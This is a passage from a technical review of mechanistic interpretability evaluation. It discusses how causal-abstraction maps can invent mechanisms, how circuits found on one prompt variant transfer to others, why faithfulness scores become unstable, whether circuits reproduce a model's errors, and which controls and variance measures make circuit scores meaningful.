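- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, the activation for 17 + 25 identifies the sum completely, so a sufficiently flexible map can work like a lookup table. It can match each activation to the carry that the algorithm assigns to it, and convert each swapped combination into an activation that makes the model output the predicted answer, even if the model never computes a carry.

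The team then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They used reversible neural networks as feature maps on several Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was name completion, and the causal model had one variable, which records whether the names run ABAB or ABBA. With an eight-layer map, IIA was nearly perfect for the largest model at every stage of training, and even before training began, although the model only started to learn the task around step 3,000. An untrained model has no mechanism for completing names, so the map must have supplied it. With linear maps, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

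Results were similar for a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal. Rotations scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which looks like evidence about where the network stores the comparisons. This difference disappeared with flexible maps, which scored nearly perfectly in every layer. They also scored over 80% on the same network with random weights.

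But for an algorithm that copies the first input, IIA stayed around 50% with every type of map. More importantly, the flexible map scored poorly when the test sentences used names that were absent from training. MIB's filter drops prompts that the model gets wrong, so it would also exclude an untrained model, but it wouldn't catch a map that supplies a false mechanism for a task the model can do.

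### Replies to the proof

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the proof. If a map gives full control over a network in the algorithm's terms, they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, in a minimal sense. But they argue that not every such claim explains much. A good explanation should predict what the system does with new inputs. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces. If the child is comparing the two relations, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the original test did not measure what it was meant to.

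On this view, the poor score on unseen names rightly exposes a false mechanism, and an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) score means little unless the paper states how the test inputs differ from the training inputs.

Other researchers restrict the hypotheses or the maps. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear maps, because success with a non-linear map is weaker evidence. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking hypotheses from established linguistic rules. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the model stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

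### Linear maps can also invent a variable

Linear maps are not safe either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) revisited the carry in Llama-3.1, using a rotation followed by an arbitrary invertible linear transformation of two of the rotated dimensions. This map is only slightly richer than a rotation, but it controlled the carry where rotations had failed.

The reason is visible in the formula for swapping one feature. If *b* is the activation on the base prompt and *s* the activation on the counterfactual prompt, the result is

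b + ⟨r, s − b⟩ w

where the map reads the feature along direction *r* and writes it along direction *w*. In a rotation, *r* and *w* are the same. In a general linear map they can differ, so the map can read from a direction that merely separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and write to an unrelated direction that raises or lowers the answer by 10. The paper calls the result a parasite feature. In a deliberately absurd example, the team made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The paper also proves that rotations can find parasite features, though under stricter conditions.

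Two checks suggest that Llama doesn't use the carry feature to add. Removing the feature's two dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. This is good evidence that the model doesn't need them, though other components might have compensated for the loss. The second check is more convincing. The team trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9, which no sensible method of addition would do, and IIA was at least 96.6% every time. Llama may still compute a carry in some non-linear form, but a high IIA from this class of map can't show that it does.

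## Retesting circuits on other inputs and on the model's errors

Whether Llama seemed to compute a carry depended partly on which sums the researchers used, and circuit scores also depend on the inputs. Researchers usually test a circuit on new prompts from the templates they used to find it, and often only on prompts that the model gets right. In 2026, one study tested circuits on reworded versions of the same task, and another tested them on prompts where the model makes mistakes.

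### From one version of a task to another

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao wrote 32 variants of four tasks: the name-completion task IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in each lettered box and then has to name the object in one of them. The researchers compared variants that differ in one respect, such as three names instead of two, passive instead of active wording, or "Person X" instead of a name.

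They found a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG, using 600 prompts and keeping 5% of the model's edges. They then scored it on 200 test prompts from its own variant and 200 from each comparable variant, using MIB's faithfulness formula. To decide whether a circuit transfers, they compared it with the circuit found on the variant being tested:

shortfall = f(circuit found on this variant) − f(circuit found on another variant)

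A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than the variation expected from the choice of test prompts, typically about 6 percentage points. They tested 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
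| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The size of the drop varies a lot. Llama's circuits for three wordings of the same sum average 0.99 on their own wording and 0.99 on the others. GPT-2's circuits for seven IOI variants average 0.66 on their own variant and 0.58 on the others. The entity-binding prompts for Qwen list eight objects and vary which one the question asks about. Qwen's circuits average 0.94 on their own position and 0.89 on the others. The drop is much larger on questions about the last object, where the dedicated circuit scores 0.93, the other seven average 0.46, and the circuit for the first object scores only 0.27.

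Rai and colleagues see the seven pairs with no transfer in either direction as the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. The table gives faithfulness in percent.

| Variants A and B | Model | Tested on A: A's circuit, B's circuit | Tested on B: B's circuit, A's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI with names, with letters | GPT-2 | 73, 60 | 83, 56 |
| IOI with names, with letters | Qwen | 93, 66 | 84, 76 |
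| IOI with names, with letters | Llama | 90, 79 | 92, 78 |
| IOI with three names, with an extra sentence | Llama | 98, 73 | 98, 91 |
| First object, last object | Llama | 97, 79 | 91, 52 |
| Third object, last object | Qwen | 108, 96 | 93, 39 |
| Fourth object, last object | Qwen | 98, 92 | 93, 63 |

The change from names to letters is the most convincing case of failed transfer, because transfer fails in all three models. The third-object pair is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule counts a drop from 108% to 96% as a failure even though 96% is closer to the model's own behaviour. The rule also wrongly counts Qwen's circuit for lists of eight objects as transferring to lists of two, where it scores 198% and the dedicated circuit scores 111%.

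A circuit may also fail to transfer only because it was poor to begin with. GPT-2's circuit for ABBA prompts scores 0.59 on ABBA and only slightly lower, 0.52, on BABA. The transfer counts as a failure because the BABA circuit scores 0.85. Readers need a circuit's scores on both the original and the new variant to tell whether it is weak or specialised.

### Different edges, same mechanism

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and found two groups of templates whose circuits share almost no edges. On one sentence, the full model correctly gave plural verbs 0.12 more probability than singular ones. A circuit found on that sentence kept a margin of 0.07, but a circuit found on a sentence from another template had a margin of −0.22, favouring singular verbs. Since nobody can test every possible template,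 Wu and colleagues doubt that a complete circuit for a task can be found.

However, few shared edges do not by themselves imply different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied only how common the words were in a copying task and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits for rare and common words had different edges. Yet the edges specific to one group of words also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small transformers trained to use two separate rules, which makes the negative result more credible. That result covers only word frequency, though, and changing a template alters much more.

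Some circuits still work when the template changes. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports an agreement circuit whose activations can be swapped between most templates. The exception is the simplest template, where activations can be moved in from the others but not out to them. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that transfer can also predict behaviour. Models that did not engage their numeral circuit on a sum written in words almost always got the sum wrong, and those that engaged it still sometimes failed.

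### The case for narrow distributions

Conmy and colleagues give the main argument against finding circuits on a broad mixture of prompts. A clearly defined behaviour isolates one algorithm, and its circuit is easier to interpret than a blend of several. Explaining a language model on its whole training distribution is also currently intractable.

An experiment by Rai and colleagues supports this argument. In Llama, a circuit found on addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while a circuit found on entity binding scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit of the same size, found on an equal mixture of the two tasks, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both of the separate circuits and 70% appeared in just one. A circuit can therefore have high faithfulness on a varied set of prompts while combining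 two mechanisms.

Their alternative is to group prompts by the model's computation instead of by a human definition of the task. They calculate every edge's importance on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar patterns of importance, and then find one circuit per cluster. On mixtures of tasks, every cluster contained prompts from a single task. Within tasks, the clusters separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer both ways, and the resulting circuits specialised clearly in four of them. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random.

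The researchers also had to set the number of clusters within a task by hand, because their automatic rule produced too many. A percentage for "cluster 3" also means little until someone works out what its prompts have in common and how to assign new prompts to it. For now, a hand-written variant has the advantage that another team can reproduce it from a description, but the conclusion applies only to that variant until someone tests others.

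### Scores of 2.49 and −0.85

Of the 817 faithfulness scores in Rai and colleagues' tables, 125 fall outside 0 to 1. The highest, 2.49, comes from testing a Qwen circuit for lettered boxes on prompts with coloured boxes. On those prompts, the full model's logit difference is almost the same as the reference's, so the score's denominator is close to zero. Resampling the test prompts could change even the dedicated circuit's score by about 122 percentage points, and the researchers excluded the pair from their transfer counts.

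The lowest score, −0.85, came from a GPT-2 circuit that EAP found for IOI with three names, tested on the same variant. EAP's circuits did poorly on nearly all the IOI variants in GPT-2, so this low score is due to the circuit as well as the scale.

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) give the raw numbers behind three unstable scores. They looked for circuits that explain Llama-3.2-1B's answer to a single multiple-choice question. Their metric is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones.

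| Question | Full model | Counterfactual prompt (0% reference) | Circuit | Faithfulness | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 1, the circuit differs from the model by 0.14, but the denominator is only 0.12. On question 2, the denominator is negative because the model favours the correct option more on the counterfactual prompt than on the real one. The circuit does worse than the model on this question, although its score of 1.32 suggests that it does better.

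The bounded score is Wu and Barez' alternative:

1 − min(|m(model) − m(circuit)| / |m(model) − m(reference)|, 1)

Clipping removes the extreme values, but the score still depends on the denominator. The circuit for question 3 is 1.09 away from the model, nearly eight times as far as the circuit for question 1, yet both score 0. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, keeps negative scores and treats them as real results rather than measurement errors. Rai and colleagues also report unclipped scores.

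How much an extreme score matters depends on the raw difference between circuit and model. Wu and colleagues found one sentence on which a circuit's distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 in larger circuits. Across sentences, the most extreme scores occurred where the denominators were smallest, and the raw difference tended to be smaller on those sentences too. They therefore recommend summing the effects across sentences before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did, so that sentences on which the model barely responds count for less.

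### Does the circuit make the same mistakes?

A faithful circuit should behave like the model even when the model is wrong. To test this, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, split prompts by whether the full model answers correctly. For each group, they measured how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model, which on errors means the same wrong answer.

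GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 IOI prompts. The manual circuit is the set of 26 heads from Wang and colleagues, but the 0% reference and the averages used here differ from those used to calculate the 87% figure.

| Task and circuit | Ablation | Faithfulness | Same answer when model is right | Same answer when model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, manual | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
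| IOI, manual | Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| IOI, ACDC | Mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| IOI, ACDC | Resample | 0.887 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | Mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | Resample | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| IOI, edge pruning | Mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| IOI, edge pruning | Resample | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |
| Docstring, manual | Mean | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
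| Docstring, manual | Resample | 0.765 | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | Mean | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | Resample | 0.842 | 66.3% | 66.3% |

Under mean ablation, the manual IOI circuit agrees with GPT-2 on 98.8% of all prompts. A rule that always chose the correct name would agree on 99.1% and reproduce none of GPT-2's errors. Average agreement over all prompts therefore barely reflects whether a circuit reproduces those errors. The automated methods could have found circuits that do, since their searches aimed to match the model's full output rather than the correct answer.

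The docstring circuit from EAP-IG is the main exception. Under mean ablation, it reproduces the model's errors slightly more often than its correct answers, which is very unlikely to happen by chance with 14 candidate answers. The model gets about 35% of the docstring prompts wrong. With errors given that weight, the EAP-IG circuit agrees with the model on 67% of all prompts, compared with 62% for the manual circuit. Ranking the two by faithfulness would wrongly put the manual circuit first, because it scores 1.017 and the EAP-IG circuit only 0.651.

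### Near ties and missing heads

Models tend to make errors on prompts where two answers are nearly tied, and any ablation can change which answer ranks higher. To check whether this explains the results, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that the model chose by a similar margin. Under mean ablation, the manual IOI circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of these correct answers and 14.8% of the errors, so near ties explain little of the gap.

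Compared with mean ablation, resampling nearly triples the share of GPT-2's errors that the manual circuit reproduces, but it seems to make the circuit wrong more often without making it much better at being wrong on the same prompts as GPT-2. On the paired prompts, the circuit with resampling agrees with GPT-2 on 71.3% of correct answers and 40.0% of errors. The average is 56%, compared with 55% for mean ablation. Choosing names at random would give 50%, and so would always choosing the correct name.

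Near ties matter more for the science questions in MIB. A Llama circuit for the hard set with 2% of the edges agreed with the model on 80.0% of the model's correct answers, but on only 46.7% of the correct answers whose margins were similar to those of the errors. It reproduced 54.9% of the errors. For Gemma-2 circuits on the easy set with 5% to 20% of the edges, agreement on correct answers and on errors still differed by 15 to 21 percentage points after pairing by margin, although that series of circuits has a CMD of 0.04.

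Much of the IOI gap comes from heads that the manual circuit leaves out. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to restore and added 63 head-position pairs. On 26,000 new prompts with 225 errors, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and raising the score of the wrong name reproduced 20.4%.

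Some of the restored heads carry information about the object being given. When the researchers replaced this information with information from a prompt about a "snack", the extended circuit switched to the correct name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. GPT-2's choice of name therefore depends partly on what the person gives, which is not part of the usual account of IOI. This finding is easy to miss in the circuit's overall agreement with the model, which rose by only about 0.1 percentage points because the extended circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers.

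### Whether to filter out the errors

One reason to keep only the prompts a model gets right is that a behaviour the model lacks may have no mechanism to find. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies why models make mistakes when closing brackets, skips the subtasks on which a model never succeeds, because activation patching cannot be applied to them.

Errors can also reverse the meaning of a score. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that when the model is wrong, a circuit can raise its normalised logit difference by being even more wrong. The paper therefore takes the absolute value of the denominator. With this change, the score rewards correct answers rather than agreement with the model, and the full model scores −1 instead of 1 if its logit difference is below the reference's.

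The argument against filtering is that it removes the evidence that would show a circuit is incomplete. It also makes models harder to compare. Punzo and colleagues kept a different half of their prompts for each model, so two models with the same faithfulness may have been tested on different sentences. Filtering doesn't guarantee a usable denominator either, since a model can answer correctly and still respond almost identically to the counterfactual prompt.

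A reasonable compromise is to exclude the model's errors when searching for a circuit but include them when testing it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, searching on equal numbers of errors and correct answers raised the share of IOI errors that ACDC's circuits reproduced from 9.3% to 44.2%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.4%. On a task where the model is right 99% of the time, that is a poor trade-off if the aim is to explain its usual behaviour. Including errors in the test set avoids this problem, provided that the paper reports the results on them separately.

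### What to state about the inputs

Readers need five pieces of information about the prompts behind an explained fraction:

- **The templates and variants.** "IOI" is not specific enough. GPT-2's circuit for two names scores 0.73 on prompts with two names and 0.42 on prompts with three.
- **The discovery and test sets.** New prompts from old templates test only whether the circuit can handle new words. A paper should say whether names, templates or both are new.
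- **Any filter for correctness.** This includes whether it applies to the search, the test or both, and how many prompts it removes for each model.
- **The size of the denominator.** Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, report normalised scores but also print GPT-2's raw scores on the normal and corrupted prompts for every task. With those two numbers, readers can convert a percentage back into logits or probabilities.
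- **Scores for subgroups, with their sizes.** These should cover each variant, and the model's correct answers and errors separately. The counts matter because errors can be rare. Zhang and colleagues left out two of MIB's tasks because the public test sets contained only seven and five errors. When there are more than two possible answers, they also suggest reporting how often the circuit corrects the model's mistake and how often it makes a different one.

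## What a score is compared with: random components, same-size circuits and repeated runs

Even when a paper states all of this about its prompts and names its 0% reference, readers need a control to judge whether an explained fraction is high. MIB and Mahale's study of 15,840 settings both include random comparisons. Random circuits are only one possible control, and several 2026 studies report results that look strong against one control but weak against another.

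### Random attention heads

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* tests single heads in GPT-2 small on a copying task. The model reads four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and must then predict the fourth. The study zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn on 100 prompts, ranked them by how much zeroing lowered the log-probability of the correct word, and tested the top five on 100 new prompts.

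Code meant to zero-ablate one attention head can easily zero the wrong numbers. GPT-2 joins the outputs of the 12 heads in a layer, 64 numbers each, into a list of 768. A matrix called the output projection then mixes these into the 768 numbers added to the residual stream. Removing one head means zeroing its 64 numbers before the projection, because zeroing 64 numbers afterwards removes part of what all 12 heads contributed. The study found the second version in existing code. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured in the two ways correlated at only 0.057, and the two top-five lists had no head in common. Both versions fit the description "we zero-ablated each head", so a paper needs to specify where in the layer the zeros go.

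Accuracy can fail to show damage when it starts near 100%, as well as when it starts at 0%. GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, although it gave the correct word a geometric mean probability of only about 44%. Zeroing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, which would reduce 44% to about 29%. A word with a probability of 29% can easily still rank first. A paper that measures damage by accuracy should therefore report the accuracy before ablation, so that readers can see how close it was to 0% or 100%.

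The study compared the top five heads with 1,000 random sets of five, and with 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the top five:

| Heads | Average drop in log-probability | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 |
| Random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random sets from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

Random sets matched by layer give a fairer comparison, because four of the top five heads are in the first two layers, where removing any head might do more damage. Removing the top five did more damage than removing any random set of either type. This gives a *p*-value of 0.001, the smallest possible with 1,000 draws.

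These heads clearly matter for copying, but they could matter just as much for other tasks. To check, the study subtracted the effect of ablating them on an arithmetic task from the effect on copying. Ablation lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.27, two thirds of its effect on copying, which left a difference of 0.139. Random sets of heads had a difference at least as large 7.8% of the time (*p* = 0.078). In a single larger rerun that the author had committed to in advance, with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 and *p* rose to 0.274. The top five heads' advantage over random heads on copying itself stayed at *p* = 0.001.

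So the claim that these heads beat random heads is well supported for damage on copying but unsupported for damage specific to copying. The result may also vary by model. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the difference was 0.492 (*p* = 0.001).

### Circuits from other tasks

Li and Subramani asked the same question about whole circuits, using six tasks and five models. They found the top 10% of units for each of 1,000 prompts, and defined a task's circuit as the units that made this list on at least half of the prompts. They then ablated the circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with two controls, a random set with the same number of units of each type and the circuits of the other five tasks:

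necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 100% to 90% without a random set of components, to 30% without the task's circuit, and to an average of 31% without another task's circuit. Necessity is then high, at 0.6, but the specificity gap is only 1 percentage point.

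The circuits made of heads and MLP blocks come close to this pattern. In the table below, reuse is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

| Units | Search method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
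| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

On most tasks, ablating the task's circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks did more damage than ablating a random set of these components. But ablating another task's circuit usually did about as much damage, because the circuits overlap heavily. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks.

This is also why the random set has to have the same mix of component types as the circuit. MLP blocks are only about 4% of the components in that model but up to 41% of a circuit. A random draw that ignored type would consist almost entirely of attention heads and would probably be too easy to beat.

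Neuron circuits are much more specific, but over 95% of the neurons that matter on a typical prompt are missing from the task's circuit. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani also tested SAE features, which were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Oddly, ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy unchanged. This may be another case of saturation, since all five models started at 100% on that task.

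Li and Subramani point out that a model may use the same machinery for many tasks, in which case a correct circuit would have a small specificity gap. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that the search went wrong, but a circuit with a small gap reveals little about how the model does one particular task.

### Perturbations of the same strength

The controls above match the number of components. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, instead matched the size of the change an ablation makes to the activations, because some places in a network may be so fragile that any change of that size does damage, whatever the component was computing.

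MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba layers, which process the patches of an image as a sequence. Mean-ablating a block changes the residual stream by the block's average output minus its actual output. The control adds the same numbers in shuffled order. If the change is (3, 0, −4), a shuffled version might be (−4, 3, 0). Both have a length of 5, but the shuffled one no longer matches what the block computed. The content effect is how much more accuracy drops under the real ablation than under the control.

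In the smallest model, ablating attention block L2B4 lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by 1.13 percentage points, more than ablating any other block, so L2B4 would rank as the most important block in a standard analysis. The shuffled changes lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average. Over all 12 blocks, the average content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The test can detect content effects where they exist. In DeiT-Small and Swin-T, two image models without Mamba layers, real ablations reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more than shuffled ones, respectively.

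The content of MambaVision's blocks matters, but the remaining blocks can make up for the loss of one. Removing a single block lowered performance by only 0.34 points on average, compared with 2.1 in DeiT-Small and 1.7 in Swin-T, so there was little room for a content effect. As a share of the drop, the content effect was 0.20 in the smallest MambaVision, 0.24 in Swin-T and 0.91 in DeiT-Small. Removing all six attention blocks together lowered performance by 20.6 points, while shuffled changes to the same blocks lowered it by 7.8, even when the shuffling preserved how the changes lined up with one another.

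A control based on a single random draw can mislead. For the first block of Swin-T, one shuffle gave a content effect of 1.65 points, but the average over ten shuffles was 0.32. Shuffling can also be too disruptive, because it moves large values into channels that are normally small. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, it lowered the score by 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore added a second control, which flips the signs of randomly chosen channels without changing their sizes. It led to the same conclusion for MambaVision.

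Noël advises dividing a feature's effect by the size of the change, which addresses the same problem in language models. Kousar and Zia suggest that search methods such as ACDC could compare each edge's effect with a size-matched control before deleting the edge, though they haven't tried it.

### Choosing between two circuits of the same size

A random set is usually an easy rival. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of plausible circuits of exactly the same size and asked whether faithfulness picks the better one. They measured two things for each circuit:

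- **Faithfulness, F.** This is the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit on 100 prompts, with a minus sign so that higher is better.
- **Held-out agreement, Q.** This is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, under resample ablation. On the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2 has to complete a span of years with a later year, Q is instead the share of valid answers.

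If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W the one with the lower Q, the pair is misranked when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

For example, one circuit might agree with the model on 97% of answers and have a KL divergence of 0.30, while the other agrees on 95% and has a divergence of 0.25. The second would rank higher on faithfulness even though it agrees with the model less often. The misranking rate is the share of all pairs, including ties, that are ranked the wrong way round like this, so a score that ranked circuits at random would have a rate slightly below 50%.

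The researchers made some of the circuits by editing published ones, swapping between one component and 75% of the components for others from outside the circuit. No search algorithm produced these, so any misranking among them must come from the evaluation. The other circuits came from four algorithms, each run 30 times per task on different prompts. In the table, Q always uses resample ablation, and only the ablation used for F changes. The last four rows combine the same four tasks.

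| Circuits compared | F with resample | F with mean | F with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, edited | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than, edited | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring, edited | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms, edited | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Found by EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Found by Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

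The rise on Greater-Than from 4.4% to 53.4% is the most dramatic result, but it is easy to misread because Q is itself a circuit score under resample ablation. In the first column, F and Q use the same ablation and differ only in their prompts and metric, while in the other columns the ablation differs too. The 53.4% therefore means that zero and resample ablation rank Greater-Than circuits differently, but it can't show which ranking is right. If Q had used zero ablation, the lowest rates might well have been in the last column. Miller and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they explained ACDC's poor score on a compiled model.

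Geng and colleagues give reasons to trust Q. The known circuits in ten InterpBench models agree with their models on 97% to 100% of answers, and the published IOI circuit agrees on 99%. Average agreement on IOI falls to 66% when they replace a fifth of that circuit and to 48% when they replace three quarters. So Q detects serious damage, at least on these tasks. But they acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism behind them.

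The range of 13.2% to 24.4% for circuits found by algorithms is more reliable because F and Q use the same ablation there. But across 959 misranked pairs, the median difference in Q was only 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 pairs differed by 5 points or more. Each Q comes from 100 prompts with three replacement prompts each, so on tasks with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is a difference of two answers out of 300. Many of these pairs might switch order on a new set of prompts. A circuit can also match the model's probabilities better overall and still lose two near ties, and such a circuit isn't obviously worse.

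The rates are probably lower for edited circuits because their quality varies much more, which makes them easier to rank. The resample results suggest that faithfulness usually separates good circuits from bad ones but is unreliable for choosing between good ones. Changing the metric doesn't help much. Over all discovered circuits on these four tasks, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, logit difference 16.4% and the difference in probability 17.6%.

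### Restoring the signals around a circuit

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Ablating the rest of the model also changes the inputs to the circuit's own components, so a circuit may score well because it happens to work with the changed inputs.

To test this, they picked 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and differed by at least 0.5 points in Q. They then restored some of the full model's signals along connections outside the circuits, and checked whether the circuit with the higher Q now also scored better on F. They tried up to 50 times per pair, restoring between 5% and 80% of the groups of connections. They counted an attempt as a success only if it also worked on the held-out prompts, and 96 of the 100 pairs had at least one success. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically 17 connections.

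This is good evidence that a circuit's rank depends on signals from outside the circuit, sometimes on very few of them, but weaker evidence that the usual replacements caused the ranking mistakes. Two circuits with similar scores may well swap ranks in at least one of 50 attempts, and the held-out check shows only that the swap is repeatable. The obvious control would be to run the same search on 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly. If most of those also reversed, restoration would be changing rankings whether or not they were right. Geng and colleagues say they ran no matched random controls.

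### Running the same search again

All of these comparisons treat the circuit as fixed, but another run of the search might have found a different one. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much circuits vary between runs for IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. It compares circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It also reports circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

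| What changed between runs | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompts, resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New sets of prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of the same size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Resampling old prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones did, which is strange. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the choice of edges is sensitive to the sample while the general mechanism is more robust, but new sets of prompts also bring sampling noise. Resampling may have had a larger effect partly because it repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals, so each run uses fewer distinct prompts. The error column isn't a fair comparison either, because the paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement, a task on which the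 circuits for one of the Llama models had errors of about 0.75.

One cause of the instability is that an edge's importance varies between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of edges in GPT-2 exactly, the standard deviation was often close to half the mean. With the faster estimates from EAP, it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to only 5% of the mean. But a search keeps only the edges above a cut-off, so a 5% change can still decide whether an edge close to the cut-off is in the circuit.

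Changing the settings had larger effects. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, one combination of settings gave a circuit with 28 edges and an error of 0.19, and another gave a circuit with 10 edges and an error of 0.20. Their Jaccard index of 0.086 implies that they share only three edges. A reader who saw only the errors would not suspect that the circuits differed. On IOI, two circuits with nine and six edges shared only one edge, though both performed poorly, with errors of 0.69 or more.

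Li and Subramani found something similar for heads and MLP blocks. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had one of 0.56.

Méloux and colleagues recommend rerunning the search on at least 100 resampled sets of prompts, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8. Their own average, 0.561, is well below that. They also note that the index weights all edges equally, so a circuit with a stable core could still score low.

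### What an error bar covers

These studies use "interval" to mean several things. In the table of attention heads, the interval for the top five covers variation in the test prompts but not in the choice of heads, which were selected on a single split of the data and then held fixed. The intervals for the random sets contain the middle 90% of the draws, and they would not shrink to zero with more prompts because the heads themselves differ. Yet the study draws both kinds as error bars in the same chart.

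A paper should therefore state what varied and what stayed fixed:

| What varies | What stays fixed | What the interval describes |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | The circuit | How much the score would change on similar prompts |
| Random sets or shuffles | The circuit and the prompts | The scores to expect without the explanation |
| Discovery prompts, with a new search each time | The settings and the model | Whether the search would find the same circuit again |
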